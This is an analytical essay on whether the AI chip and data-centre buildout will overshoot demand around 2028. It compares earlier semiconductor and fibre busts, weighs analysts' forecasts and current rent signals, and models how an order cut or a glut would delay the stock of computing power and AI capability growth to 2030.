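AI companies and their suppliers respond to these worries by pointing to a shortage of computing power. Kress told investors in August that the growth of the leading labs "isn't limited by their technology or customer demand. It's limited by compute." If that is right, each new data centre brings in revenue soon after it opens, and the risk of a sudden cut in spending is small. On the same call, Jensen Huang said that an AI agent uses 15 to 100 times as much computing power as a human user, depending on the task, and that companies will run far more agents than they have employees.

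High rents for old accelerators and Azure's rapid growth support this reply. People are paying more for the same machines, which would be hard to explain if computing power were plentiful. But a shortage at today's prices does not prove that users will pay enough to cover the full cost of what the industry is building. Some renters are start-ups spending investors' money, and they would rent less if the funding stopped.

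A company can need more computing power before it earns a profit from it, as Meta does with its AI product Muse. Meta says Muse is very expensive to run but will become profitable after its cost efficiency improves more than tenfold in the next year and its revenue grows. If use grew less than tenfold in that time, Meta would need less computing power to run Muse than it does now.

Nvidia's price increases will test how much customers are willing to pay. Bill Birmingham of the investment firm Rex Financial wrote in August that Nvidia was raising prices by about 15% to cover the higher cost of memory, and called this dangerous while customers' returns from AI were still unknown. In the rental example, a 15% rise in the cost of an accelerator and its building raises the rent an owner needs from about $1.70 an hour to $1.85. Rents are well above that level, so owners can absorb the increase,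 but each increase leaves less room for rents to fall before owners stop ordering.

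## Will AI chip capacity overshoot? The cases compared

The table compares the earlier booms with the AI expansion. Lead times are approximate, and the one for fibre is a guess based on when new networks opened.

| Boom | What companies built, and for whom | Lead time | How they paid | What broke | Depth and length of the slump | What became of the assets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
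| DRAM, 1993–98 | Memory factories, for PC makers | 2–3 years | Profits, parent companies | New supply outran PC demand | Prices fell roughly 90%; recovery took nearly three years | Some makers left; one plant became a foundry |
| Fibre, 1996–2002 | Long-distance networks, for internet and business traffic | 1–3 years | Bonds, shares, some supplier loans | Traffic grew far more slowly than carriers expected | Investment halved in three years; the surplus lasted about a decade | New owners bought networks cheaply and lit the fibre gradually |
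| Foundries, 2000–03 | Production lines, for chip designers | About a year for machines, longer for buildings | Mostly profits | Makers of network equipment had too many parts | TSMC's utilisation fell from 105% to 41% and took eight quarters to recover | The newest lines filled first; some old ones closed |
| DRAM, 2006–09 | Memory factories, for PC makers | 2–3 years | Profits, easy credit | Makers kept expanding after Windows Vista disappointed | One standard chip lost 75% of its price in 2008; prices settled only in 2013 | Some plants went on producing for Micron |
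| DRAM, 2017–19 | Memory, largely for cloud companies | 2–3 years | Profits | Cloud companies ran down their stocks | Prices fell 61% in five quarters | Factories kept running |
| Shortage and glut, 2021–23 | Foundry and memory capacity, for phone, PC and car makers | 1–3 years | Profits, customers' advance payments | Phone and PC demand fell | Three memory makers lost about $23 billion in 2023 | AI later absorbed the memory; some foundry lines stayed idle |
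| Nvidia, 2022 | Stocks and orders of chips, mainly for gamers and data centres | Over a year of orders | Own cash | Gaming demand fell | Revenue fell 28% and recovered after five quarters | Nvidia wrote down the surplus |
| AI, 2023 onwards | Chips, memory, packaging and data centres, for cloud companies and AI labs | 2–3 years for factories | Profits, bonds, private credit, venture capital, supplier guarantees | – | – | – |

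### What the busts have in common

Before most of these busts, companies planned capacity on the assumption that recent growth would continue, and they relied on orders inflated by shortages. Rivals expanded at the same time, and much of the new capacity opened after growth had slowed. The memory bust of 2018–2019 fits this pattern least well, because makers had struggled to raise output beforehand and the slump came mainly from customers' stockpiles.

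The AI expansion already has most of these features. Suppliers of memory, wafers and substrates are all building for the same Nvidia forecast, and their customers have good reason to order more than they need. Something similar is happening with electricity. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chips and data centres, reported in June 2026 that requests for large grid connections in the United States had passed a terawatt, up from over half a terawatt in December. It considers the vast majority speculative. A terawatt is about 20 times the data-centre capacity the firm expects to open worldwide in 2027.

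Stacy Rasgon, a chip analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, calls the AI boom a demand cycle, according to Fireside Alpha's *Battle for the AI Data Center*. He contrasts it with the supply cycles familiar in memory, in which a shortage leads everyone to add capacity and some of the orders turn out to be excess. But a boom that begins with real demand can still end in overcapacity. PC makers did need more memory in 1995, and memory makers are now responding to a shortage by building factories.

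### Goldberg and Bajarin on 2028

鲍's *AI瓶颈大辩论* describes a debate about the AI chip cycle between two analysts, Jay Goldberg and Ben Bajarin, on the podcast *The Circuit* on 9 September 2026. Both agreed that suppliers held back from building new sites until Nvidia, Broadcom and the cloud companies signed large long-term agreements around the end of 2025. New factories and packaging lines take 24 to 36 months, so most of the output will arrive in 2028.

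Goldberg expects a glut. He says every upswing of the past 50 years ended in serious overcapacity, though people claimed each time that this one was different. He points to nearly 20 new TSMC factories and packaging sites, seven large Micron memory plants, and expansion at Samsung, SK hynix and Intel. He also expects double and triple orders to vanish once delivery times shorten. Chipmakers would then cut prices to keep their machines busy, and Nvidia's gross margin of over 70% would fall.

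Bajarin expects 2027 to be perhaps the tightest year for supply in the industry's history, with demand still 5 to 10% above supply in 2028. He thinks video, audio and longer chains of reasoning will use up the new capacity. Bajarin chairs the market research company Creative Strategies and has publicly committed himself to an AI "giga cycle", according to eeNews Europe. His earlier forecasts were too low. He expected annual chip sales to pass $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and they are on course to pass it easily in 2026.

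The two forecasts are closer than they sound. Suppose demand grows 75% in 2028 and ends the year 7.5% above supply, roughly as Bajarin expects. With the same supply, 47% growth would leave demand about 10% below supply. Demand could therefore grow by nearly half in a year and still leave factories idle or chips unsold.

Goldberg is right about how past booms ended, but it is hard to predict from them when this one will end. The price war he predicts is also more typical of memory chipmakers than of foundries, since TSMC's revenue per wafer rose in 2001. Counting construction projects can overstate future supply, because chipmakers can finish a building and leave it empty.

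Other forecasters mostly put the risk in the same period. SiliconANGLE's *Forecasting the AI bubble* (August 2026) puts the highest risk in 2028–2029, with 2029 the most likely year for a broad break. Its base case is that shortages last through 2027 or longer. Some of the companies SiliconANGLE covers sponsor its research arm, which if anything gives it a reason to be optimistic. Deloitte, which advises chip companies, thought orders for 2026 were solid but that 2027 and 2028 could differ greatly from current expectations. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in February that the shortage would not ease until 2028, according to Tunguz. Intel is looking for foundry customers, so a long shortage would benefit it.

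*AI super cycle lifts semiconductors* (Li, 2026) reports that China's chip industry association warned in June of distorted demand and overheated capital spending. SK hynix, by contrast, expects memory chips to stay in short supply until 2030, but it is also asking customers to sign five-year contracts.

Forecasters have mostly underestimated this boom so far. In May 2025 IBM and the trade group SEMI surveyed 800 executives at companies that buy or supply chips, and reported that demand for AI accelerators would grow 50 to 70% by 2028. Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled in the year to October 2026. Such underestimates are a reason to distrust any precise date for a glut, but they are weak evidence that one won't come.

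### Rich buyers and long contracts

The largest buyers of accelerators are far richer than the telecom carriers were, so a wave of bankruptcies among them is unlikely. They could still cut their orders. In late 2018, many of the same cloud companies reduced their memory purchases at the same time, though none was in financial trouble.

Rich buyers also have alternatives to Nvidia. According to 李's *SemiAnalysis创始人深度解析*, a report of a conference panel on 23 October, Google sells its TPUs to outside customers, Amazon is improving software support for its Trainium chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic are designing their own chips. Nvidia could therefore have unsold accelerators while computing power as a whole is still scarce.

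Long-term contracts have usually held in part. In 2001, Cisco's suppliers seem to have settled for part of what they were promised, and GlobalFoundries' customers mostly renegotiated after 2022. Nvidia kept most of its supply commitments in 2022, at a cost of more than $1 billion. Contracts seem to hold best when the buyer has plenty of money and will need the supplier again. Both are true of the large cloud companies that have signed memory agreements.

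They are less true of AI labs. OpenAI reportedly agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over five years, starting in 2027. That is nearly half of Oracle's $638 billion order backlog, and Oracle expects only 12% of the backlog, or about $77 billion, to become revenue within a year. SiliconANGLE puts OpenAI's total commitments at roughly $600–665 billion through 2030, many times its yearly revenue. Even if Oracle's contract is enforceable, Oracle may not collect the full amount, because OpenAI may be unable to pay it.

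A surplus can also appear while everyone honours their contracts. In early December brokers said that AI start-ups had rented more servers than they needed and were quietly trying to pass them on, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. A start-up that sublets its servers still pays the cloud company, so the cloud company's accounts look healthy even as the sublet servers compete with new ones for customers.

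### Do bottlenecks prevent overbuilding, or only delay it?

Bajarin calls the shortages a kind of safety valve. He argues that railways, canals and mobile networks all attracted far too much investment, but that AI companies cannot overbuild as easily because they cannot get enough chips, buildings or power. Rasgon made a similar argument at the October panel, contrasting today's limits with the dark fibre of the internet bubble. SiliconANGLE thinks the same shortages mainly delay the point at which it becomes clear how much capacity customers will pay for.

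Whether capacity overshoots depends on which limits ease first. SemiAnalysis's *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecasts 50 gigawatts of new data centres in 2027, about as much as the world had built by the end of 2024. It counts more than 24 gigawatts in an advanced stage of construction at just 40 sites. The investor Brad Gerstner thinks only about 25 gigawatts will open.

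Nvidia's expected data-centre sales for fiscal 2028 would equip 17 to 28 gigawatts of capacity, depending on which generation customers buy. Buildings and power will stay scarce if Gerstner is right, but if SemiAnalysis is right, Nvidia's systems will fill between a third and a little over half of the new space. Other companies' accelerators and ordinary servers would have to fill the rest, or some of it would stand empty. SemiAnalysis thought in October that there was already some surplus of GPUs relative to powered buildings, and that in 2028 the surplus could be in data centres instead, according to 华尔街见闻's *SemiAnalysis：现在GPU过剩，2028年数据中心就过剩了*.

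The limits on chip factories take longer to lift. Rasgon thinks chipmakers will spend about $155 billion on machines in 2026, well below some forecasts of over $200 billion, because they lack cleanroom space for more. New cleanrooms start opening in 2027, and more of the capacity arrives in 2028 and 2029. According to Longport, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expected in March that factory capacity would remain a constraint through 2030. If so, supply in 2028 will rise less than Goldberg fears. But when machines are scarce, chipmakers have a reason to order early, and early orders are hard to stop, as TSMC found in 2001.

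Financing now limits new capacity too. Unsecured bonds from CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, yield nearly 15%. Patel told the October panel that a year or two earlier, almost any cloud company could borrow if it paid a high enough rate, but that many now need a long contract with a strong customer first. He estimates that companies other than hyperscalers account for nearly half of the demand for new capacity. Telecom carriers and Taiwan's DRAM makers could borrow easily until shortly before their busts, so lenders' caution in 2026 is a real difference. Nvidia reduces that difference, however, when it guarantees part of a neocloud's income.

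These limits have probably made the boom slower and longer. They do much less to prevent a surplus in one part of the supply chain, because companies that can expand keep doing so while they wait for the other parts to catch up. Memory seems the most likely place for factory capacity to exceed demand, and I think the chance of that happening by 2029 is better than even. Memory makers are earning enormous margins, several are expanding at once, and most of their new buildings open at about the same time.

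### Chips that wait for power

In most earlier busts, buyers had stockpiled chips they were not using. This could also happen with accelerators, because it is no longer safe to assume that customers are so short of computing power that they install every chip at once. Amazon is allegedly receiving billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia racks every month, although some of its sites are not ready and have no electricity for them, according to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had described the same problem a year earlier.

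The size of this stock is very uncertain. Zitron (2026), who sells a newsletter highly critical of the AI boom, estimates in *Where're All The AI Chips?* that over $200 billion of GPUs are sitting in warehouses. That is about half of Nvidia's expected data-centre sales for the fiscal year, which seems too high given how fast cloud revenue has grown. But even a much smaller stock would let Amazon or Microsoft cut orders for a quarter or two without slowing its own expansion.

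Accelerators also lose value in storage because they are a generation behind after two years, whereas carriers could leave fibre unused for ten years and then put it into service.

The short lives of accelerators would not do much at first to clear a surplus of computing power, because most of the machines in service are new. If installations double every year, three quarters of the accelerators in service are less than two years old, and those reaching six years old equal less than 2% of the latest year's installations. Owners might retire some machines early to free electricity for better ones, but that would mean buying new chips during a glut.

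### Does efficiency reduce demand or raise it?

Suppose a new accelerator does three times as much work as the old one for the same price. If customers want twice as much work done, they need a third fewer accelerators. If they want five times as much, they need two thirds more. Economists call the second case, in which greater efficiency increases the total use of a resource, the Jevons paradox.

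So far AI has behaved like the second case, with demand evidently growing faster than efficiency. Blackwell chips cost about 50% more than Hopper chips but did 3 to 30 times as much work, according to figures in 李, so the price of a given amount of work fell by 50 to 95%. Yet one-year rents for the H100, a Hopper chip, rose 40% from their low in October 2025, according to SemiAnalysis.

In July, Patel gave an example from his own company, reported by 张 in *SemiAnalysis最新访谈*. A task that took an older model 100,000 tokens might take a newer one 25,000. When SemiAnalysis moved to a better version of Anthropic's Claude, its spending fell for a week and then climbed, because staff found they could do things that had been impossible before. The firm's AI spending rose from under $100,000 a year to about $11 million in roughly eight months. SemiAnalysis is an enthusiastic user and hardly typical,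 but its experience shows why a drop in tokens per task need not reduce spending for long.

The telecom bust is the main evidence on the other side. Optical advances let each strand of fibre carry far more data, but internet traffic still only doubled each year. People needed years to get fast home connections and find uses such as video. AI agents can use extra computing power much sooner because they don't need a new cable to each home. Demand for AI therefore probably responds faster to lower prices. It could still respond too slowly for a year or two, and a year is long enough for an inventory correction.

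### What turned first, and where it stands now

Suppliers have been poor at warning of downturns. TSMC in 2000 and SK hynix in 2018 both sounded confident just before their orders fell. Prices, inventories and the behaviour of weaker buyers were usually better warning signs.

| Indicator | In earlier cycles | Early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price of capacity in service | Bandwidth prices fell about 65% a year for two years | Some accelerator rents are falling sharply |
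| Memory prices | Fell in the same quarter as orders in 2018 | NAND is falling on the spot market; DRAM contract prices are still rising |
| Buyers' stocks | Cisco's provisions for surplus parts doubled before its sales collapsed | Amazon reportedly has racks without power; Chinese cloud companies hold large memory stocks |
| Orders from weaker buyers | Display-chip designers cut orders before foundry lines emptied in 2022 | Chinese cloud companies have cut memory orders; some AI start-ups are subletting servers |
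| Cost of credit | Lenders withdrew from telecom carriers in 2001 | Some neocloud bonds yield nearly 15% |
| Largest buyers' plans | Cloud companies cut memory orders suddenly in 2018 | Amazon and Alphabet plan large increases for 2027 |

Rents have changed the most. In March, SemiAnalysis asked every neocloud it knew for a small cluster, and none had one available. In mid-November, Nvidia still said rents were rising. By the end of that month, rents on multi-year contracts for some of its most advanced chips had fallen 30 to 40% within weeks, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), which relays The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*.

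Other prices fell by less. The rental platform Ornn recorded an 8.8% drop in the hourly rent for the B200, a Blackwell chip, between 8 and 24 November. The head of Featherless AI said the company had rented Blackwell chips on contracts of three to five years at 20% below October's average. SpaceX cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour per GPU to $10–12. Elon Musk confirmed the cut but said prices for large training clusters were still rising. SpaceX rents out chips, so he has an interest in customers believing this.

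The fall is harder to interpret because its reported causes may not last equally long. A new US export order kept chips on the American market that would otherwise have gone abroad, and that effect should fade once buyers absorb them. More expensive credit and delayed data centres have also reduced demand, and those effects could last. SiliconANGLE's most serious warning sign is a fall in both rents and the share of machines doing paid work. The subletting start-ups suggest that some machines have lost their users, but there is no good measure of how many.

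Rents are still high enough to justify new orders. In October, Rasgon cited estimates that short-term rentals could bring in about $50 billion per gigawatt (presumably per year), while a gigawatt of AI data centre cost a little over $60 billion to build. At those rents, an owner would recover the investment in about 15 months before running costs, or about two years if rents fell 40%. Owners with long contracts earn less and have a smaller margin. A second fall of the same size would matter much more, especially to neoclouds that borrow at 15%.

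## What an overshoot or a cut in orders would do to computing power by 2030

If rents fell far enough, companies would stop ordering accelerators, but they would still have the ones already installed. The compute stock would keep growing through a bust, but more slowly. A bust could still make a large difference by 2030, because most of the machines that will be running then do not exist yet. If the stock doubles every year, companies have yet to buy 15 of every 16 units of computing power that will be in service at the end of 2030.

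### The stock in 2026

The research group Epoch AI measures computing power in H100 equivalents. It compares the number of 8-bit calculations a chip can do per second with that of Nvidia's H100, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3. Its newsletter *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that suppliers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two.

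The stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that sales of new computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. It sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. If the stock grows between 2.5-fold and threefold in 2026, suppliers will have sold 50 to 60 million H100 equivalents in total by the end of the year.

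These figures are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates an uncertainty range of about a factor of two. The figures also measure theoretical computing power, which is only part of what makes a machine useful. Jason Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The capacity to serve users may therefore slow less than raw computing power does.

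### A model of the stock

Next year's stock is this year's stock, less the machines that owners retire, plus new output. New output is the money buyers spend multiplied by the computing power each dollar buys:

$$\text{stock}_{t+1} = \text{stock}_t - \text{retirements}_{t+1} + \text{spending}_{t+1} \times \text{performance per dollar}_{t+1}.$$

The illustration below assumes that the stock of computing power is 1 at the end of 2026 and would double every year without a bust. No machines are retired. Spending and performance per dollar both start at 1 in 2027, and performance per dollar rises 40% a year. These assumptions keep the arithmetic simple. Epoch AI puts the historical improvement in AI chips at about 30% a year, a little slower than the 40% used here.

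Doubling the stock of computing power every year would be slower than it has been growing, but would still require spending to rise 43% a year. If buyers spend $1 trillion in 2027, they would have to spend $2.9 trillion in 2030. Growing the stock 2.5-fold a year would take $5.7 trillion in 2030, roughly 5% of the world's present output.

In the first scenario, buyers cut their orders. Spending halves in 2028, stays flat in 2029 and then resumes its old growth rate. In the second, a glut, spending stays at its 2027 level and suppliers compete for it. Prices fall a further 30% in 2028 and stay that much lower.

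| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No bust: spending | – | 1 | 1.43 | 2.04 | 2.92 |
| No bust: performance per dollar | – | 1 | 1.4 | 1.96 | 2.74 |
| No bust: stock at year end | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Order cut: spending | – | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Order cut: performance per dollar | – | 1 | 1.4 | 1.96 | 2.74 |
| Order cut: stock at year end | 1 | 2 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
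| Glut: spending | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Glut: performance per dollar | – | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.92 |
| Glut: stock at year end | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6.8 | 10.7 |

After the order cut, the stock reaches 5.6 at the end of 2030, about a third of what it would have been. Without a bust it would have passed 5.6 in the middle of 2029, so the delay is about a year and a half. The delay would keep growing until it settled at about two years, because output in 2030 is only as large as the output originally due in 2028.

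The glut delays the stock of computing power by about seven months. Buyers spend 46% less over the four years than they would have without a bust, but end up with only 33% less computing power. The stock stays on schedule in 2028 because lower prices exactly offset the missing growth in spending. If spending stayed flat and prices fell no further than usual, the stock would reach 8.1, a year late.

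A halving of spending would be severe, but wireline telecom investment fell even further, by 57%, between 2000 and 2002. The cloud companies' pullback of late 2018 was much milder and shorter. If AI spending only paused for a year in 2028 and then resumed its earlier growth, the stock would reach 11.8 about five months later than it would have without the pause.

### Who could afford a 30% price cut

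Nvidia could cut its prices by 30% and still make a gross profit on each chip. If a chip sells for $100 at a gross margin of 75%, it costs $25 to make. At $70, Nvidia would earn $45 per chip, a margin of 64%. Its gross profit per chip would fall 40%, but it would still have good reason to keep selling.

But buyers also pay for buildings and power equipment, whose prices may not fall. Nvidia's equipment makes up at most about two thirds of the cost of an AI data centre, so a 30% cut in its prices would lower the total cost by only about 20%. The stock would then reach 9.6 in the glut case, nearly nine months late. To lower the total cost by 30% on its own, Nvidia would have to cut its prices by 45%, which would leave it a margin of about 55% if its own costs stayed the same. Cheaper memory would help, and memory makers have room to cut prices because their margins are even higher than Nvidia's.

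### Changing the growth rate and retirements

The first row below repeats the illustration, and each of the others changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Stock in 2030, no bust | After order cut | Delay | After glut | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 16 | 5.6 | 18 months | 10.7 | 7 months |
| Stock would grow 1.5-fold a year | 5.1 | 3.1 | 15 months | 5.9 | 4 months early |
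| Stock would grow 2.5-fold a year | 39 | 8.7 | 20 months | 15.6 | 12 months |
| Performance per dollar rises 1.3-fold a year | 16 | 5.2 | 20 months | 9.4 | 9 months |
| Owners retire 10% of the stock each year | 14.6 | 4.8 | 19 months | 9.4 | 8 months |
| Owners retire 20% of the stock each year | 13.4 | 4.1 | 21 months | 8.4 | 8 months |

The delay after an order cut is fairly stable, at 15 to 21 months. But the share of computing power lost ranges from about 40% if the stock would otherwise have grown slowly to nearly 80% if it would have grown 2.5-fold a year.

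The effect of a glut depends more on the growth rate. If the stock of computing power would otherwise have grown only 1.5-fold a year, spending would have risen just 7% a year. The fall in prices more than makes up for the lost growth in spending, so buyers have more computing power in 2030 than they would have had without a glut.

How long chips last is disputed, but retirements would have a fairly small effect on computing power by 2030. If machines last six years, only those installed by the end of 2024 will be retired by the end of 2030. By Epoch AI's figures, those machines make up about an eighth of the stock at the end of 2026, or 0.12 in the model. In a bust, owners would probably also keep old machines longer, since they would not be buying replacements.

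### What happens to the installed machines

In the earlier rental example, owners keep their machines running but order no new ones when rents are between about $0.63 and $1.70 an hour.

If an owner cannot repay its loans, someone else gets the machines cheaply. The accelerator in that example cost $50,000, including its share of the building. Suppose a lender sells it for $15,000 after a year. A buyer that expects to use it for five more years needs only about $1.00 an hour to break even.

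Meanwhile, new accelerators have come to offer 1.4 times as much performance per dollar. They can do the same work for about $1.20 an hour, which is still too expensive to compete with the resold machine. A year later they can do it for about $0.86, and buying new makes sense again. In this example, distressed sales hold back new orders for a year or so and then lose most of their effect. After the telecom bust, bandwidth buyers waited much longer to order new capacity because the cheap fibre they had bought went out of date more slowly.

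One company can take over another's data centre without moving the chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. A shortage led to that deal, but failing neoclouds could transfer their sites in much the same way.

The buyers would probably be companies with plenty of cash. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A wave of neocloud failures would probably raise that share. An AI lab with growing revenue could rent far more computing power for the same money, while one that depended on new investment might have to give up machines it was already using.

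### The shortage that could follow

The order-cut scenario assumes that spending grows again from its lower level. If buyers instead regained their confidence and spent the 2.92 they had originally planned for 2030, they could buy 8 units of computing power at normal prices. The stock would then reach 11.7 only five months late.

Suppliers could not deliver that much, because they would have to raise output eightfold in a single year after two years with little reason to build. Factories take two or three years to build, so a chipmaker that cancelled one in 2028 and revived it in 2029 would get little output from it before 2031.

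Suppose chipmakers had enough factory capacity for the 2 units due in 2028 and then stopped adding any. If better designs let the same factories turn out 1.4 times as much computing power each year as the year before, they could produce 3.9 units in 2030. The stock would reach 7.6, about 13 months late. At normal prices those 3.9 units would cost 1.43, but buyers have 2.92 to spend, so prices could double. This is roughly what happened to memory buyers after memory makers cut investment in 2023.

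The severity of the shortage would depend on what suppliers had cancelled. Factories due to open in 2028 are already hard to stop, as TSMC's were in 2001. A cut in orders in 2028 would mostly affect capacity due in 2030 and after, and suppliers that build empty factory shells first could restart sooner than others.

### The largest training runs

Total computing power is a poor guide to the size of the largest training runs, because a lab can choose how much of its computing power to use for a single run. OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between R&D and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Most of its R&D computing power in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

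Suppose a lab normally uses 10% of its computing power for its largest training run, 40% for experiments and 50% for serving users, and that its stock of computing power follows the model. After the order cut, it has 5.6 units in 2030 instead of 16. The training run it had planned would then take 28% of its stock, or 2.8 times the usual share.

| | 2027 | 2030, no bust | 2030 after cut, usual shares | 2030 after cut, planned run size |
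| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest run | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Experiments | 0.8 | 6.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Serving users | 1.0 | 8.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Total | 2.0 | 16.0 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

The lab would give up about a fifth of the experiments and a fifth of the service to users that it could otherwise have managed after the cut. Both would still be more than twice as large as in 2027, but the lab would have lost over 70% of the experiments it had planned, which it uses to learn what to put into the large run. Serving fewer users would also reduce its revenue at a bad time. In the glut case, the lab would need only 1.5 times the usual share, or about 15%.

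Epoch AI argued in 2025 that labs could keep training runs growing fivefold a year for another one or two years, even if their total computing power grew more slowly, by giving the runs a larger share of it. If the total grows 2.2-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI's investment in computing power, a training run's share would rise from, say, 10% to 23% after one year and 52% after two. In the third year, a run would need more computing power than the lab has.

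Labs could also take a larger share of the world's computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15 to 20% of what was running at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped labs together probably used less than half. If two labs with a combined 20% share quadrupled their computing power every year while the world total tripled, their share would pass 40% in two and a half years and 80% in five. A bust might let a financially healthy lab gain share faster by renting capacity that others could no longer afford.

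Large training runs also need many chips at one site or a few well-connected sites. The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the biggest sites of 2029 and 2030 were late or half empty, a lab with enough chips in total might still struggle to use them for a single run.

### From computing power to AI progress

It is much less certain how far slower growth in computing power would hold back AI itself. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) is the most explicit attempt to estimate this. It measures progress by the "time horizon" that the research organisation METR reports for AI agents. An agent's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do software tasks that the agent completes in 50% of attempts. Time horizons doubled about every seven months between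 2019 and 2025.

Their model starts with training compute *C* and a multiplier *A* for the quality of algorithms. Twice as good an algorithm has the same effect as twice the compute. If a 1% rise in either lengthens the time horizon by *γ*%, then

$$\text{growth of horizon} = \gamma \times (\text{growth of } C + \text{growth of } A).$$

Better algorithms come from experiments, which use compute *E*. The model borrows a standard equation from the economics of research:

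$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}.$$

Because *β* is positive, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. Dividing both sides by *A* gives a growth rate for *A* proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β. This rate can hold steady only if *E*^λ and *A*^β grow equally fast, so in the long run algorithms improve at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of experimental compute.

Finally, if training and experiments each keep a fixed share of a lab's R&D compute, *C* and *E* grow at the same rate as the total:

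$$\text{growth of horizon} = \gamma \left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) \times \text{growth of R\&D compute}.$$

Since the time horizon and R&D compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, Whitfill and colleagues infer that *γ* is constant. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon.

They put *γ* at about 0.45 and take *λ*/*β*, about 0.95, from earlier work, which gives a multiplier of about 0.89. If R&D compute followed the order-cut scenario, agents at the end of 2030 would manage tasks about 40% as long as they would have without a bust. That would put them a year and a half behind, the same delay as the stock.

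The paper's forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, which The Information reported in September 2025. In those projections, OpenAI's computing power grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. In the forecast, agents that complete one-month tasks half the time therefore arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and agents that complete them 80% of the time arrive seven years later than they otherwise would.

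These delays are longer than those in the stock model because the slowdown never ends. If growth halves for good in 2028, a milestone due one year later comes a year late, and one due four years later comes four years late. After a temporary bust, every later milestone comes late by about the same amount, up to two years in the order-cut case. The two kinds of delay can't simply be added, because a bust would replace part of the growth that OpenAI had planned.

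### How good is the evidence?

Computing power and the time horizon both rose steadily for six years, but so did many other things, such as OpenAI's staff, which grew about 1.6-fold a year. The trends alone cannot show whether computing power or something else caused the time horizon to rise.

Whitfill and colleagues compared models within two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. In both families, the time horizon rose with compute at a similar and fairly constant rate. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its compute. The gains seemed to weaken slightly for the largest models. If that weakening is real, slower growth in compute would delay progress more, and the delay for one-week tasks would grow from two years to seven.

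This test supports the first equation, because it shows that more training compute helps when the algorithms stay the same. It doesn't support the second, because it doesn't show whether better algorithms depend on experimental compute.

Recent progress fits the model less well. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen faster since labs introduced reasoning models in late 2024, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored above that faster trend in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Worldwide sales of new computing power had slowed sharply by then. But OpenAI's computing power was still quadrupling every year up to the end of 2025, so this is only weak evidence that progress no longer tracks computing power.

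### Longer waits for larger clusters

Computing power might grow more slowly even without a bust. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that each tenfold increase in a lab's computing power adds about a year to the time needed to get it. A lab can rent $30 million worth of GPUs almost at once. It takes about half a year to buy up to $1 billion worth, and one to two years to build a data centre costing a few billion dollars. For $300 billion worth of computing power, the industry needs new leading-edge chip factories, which take four to five years to build.

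The waits matter because investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase at once. They would rather pay for a tenfold increase and see what it earns before deciding on the next, so a longer wait at each step delays the next decision. On its 2025 trend, OpenAI would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected the longer waits to delay it to around 2035. One extra year per tenfold increase would account for only about two of those five years. The rest comes from letting the delays accumulate from one step to the next.

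The estimate is rough. Elsewhere in the essay the lengthening seems to be eight months rather than a year, and Epoch AI allows that it could be four. OpenAI has also not slowed down yet. It expected to spend about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, whereas the trend in the essay was 2.2-fold growth. But the argument suggests that a bust would cause a longer delay at the scale of 2028 than it would have in 2023, because investors who stopped paying for $300 billion projects could not restart them in a few months.

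### Could algorithms or cheap computing power make up for it?

Whitfill and colleagues leave researchers, whether human or AI, out of their model's equation for algorithms, a modeling assumption they call contestable. In the model, a thousand extra AI researchers would therefore achieve nothing without more compute for their experiments. This rules out a software-only takeoff, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster on the same chips.

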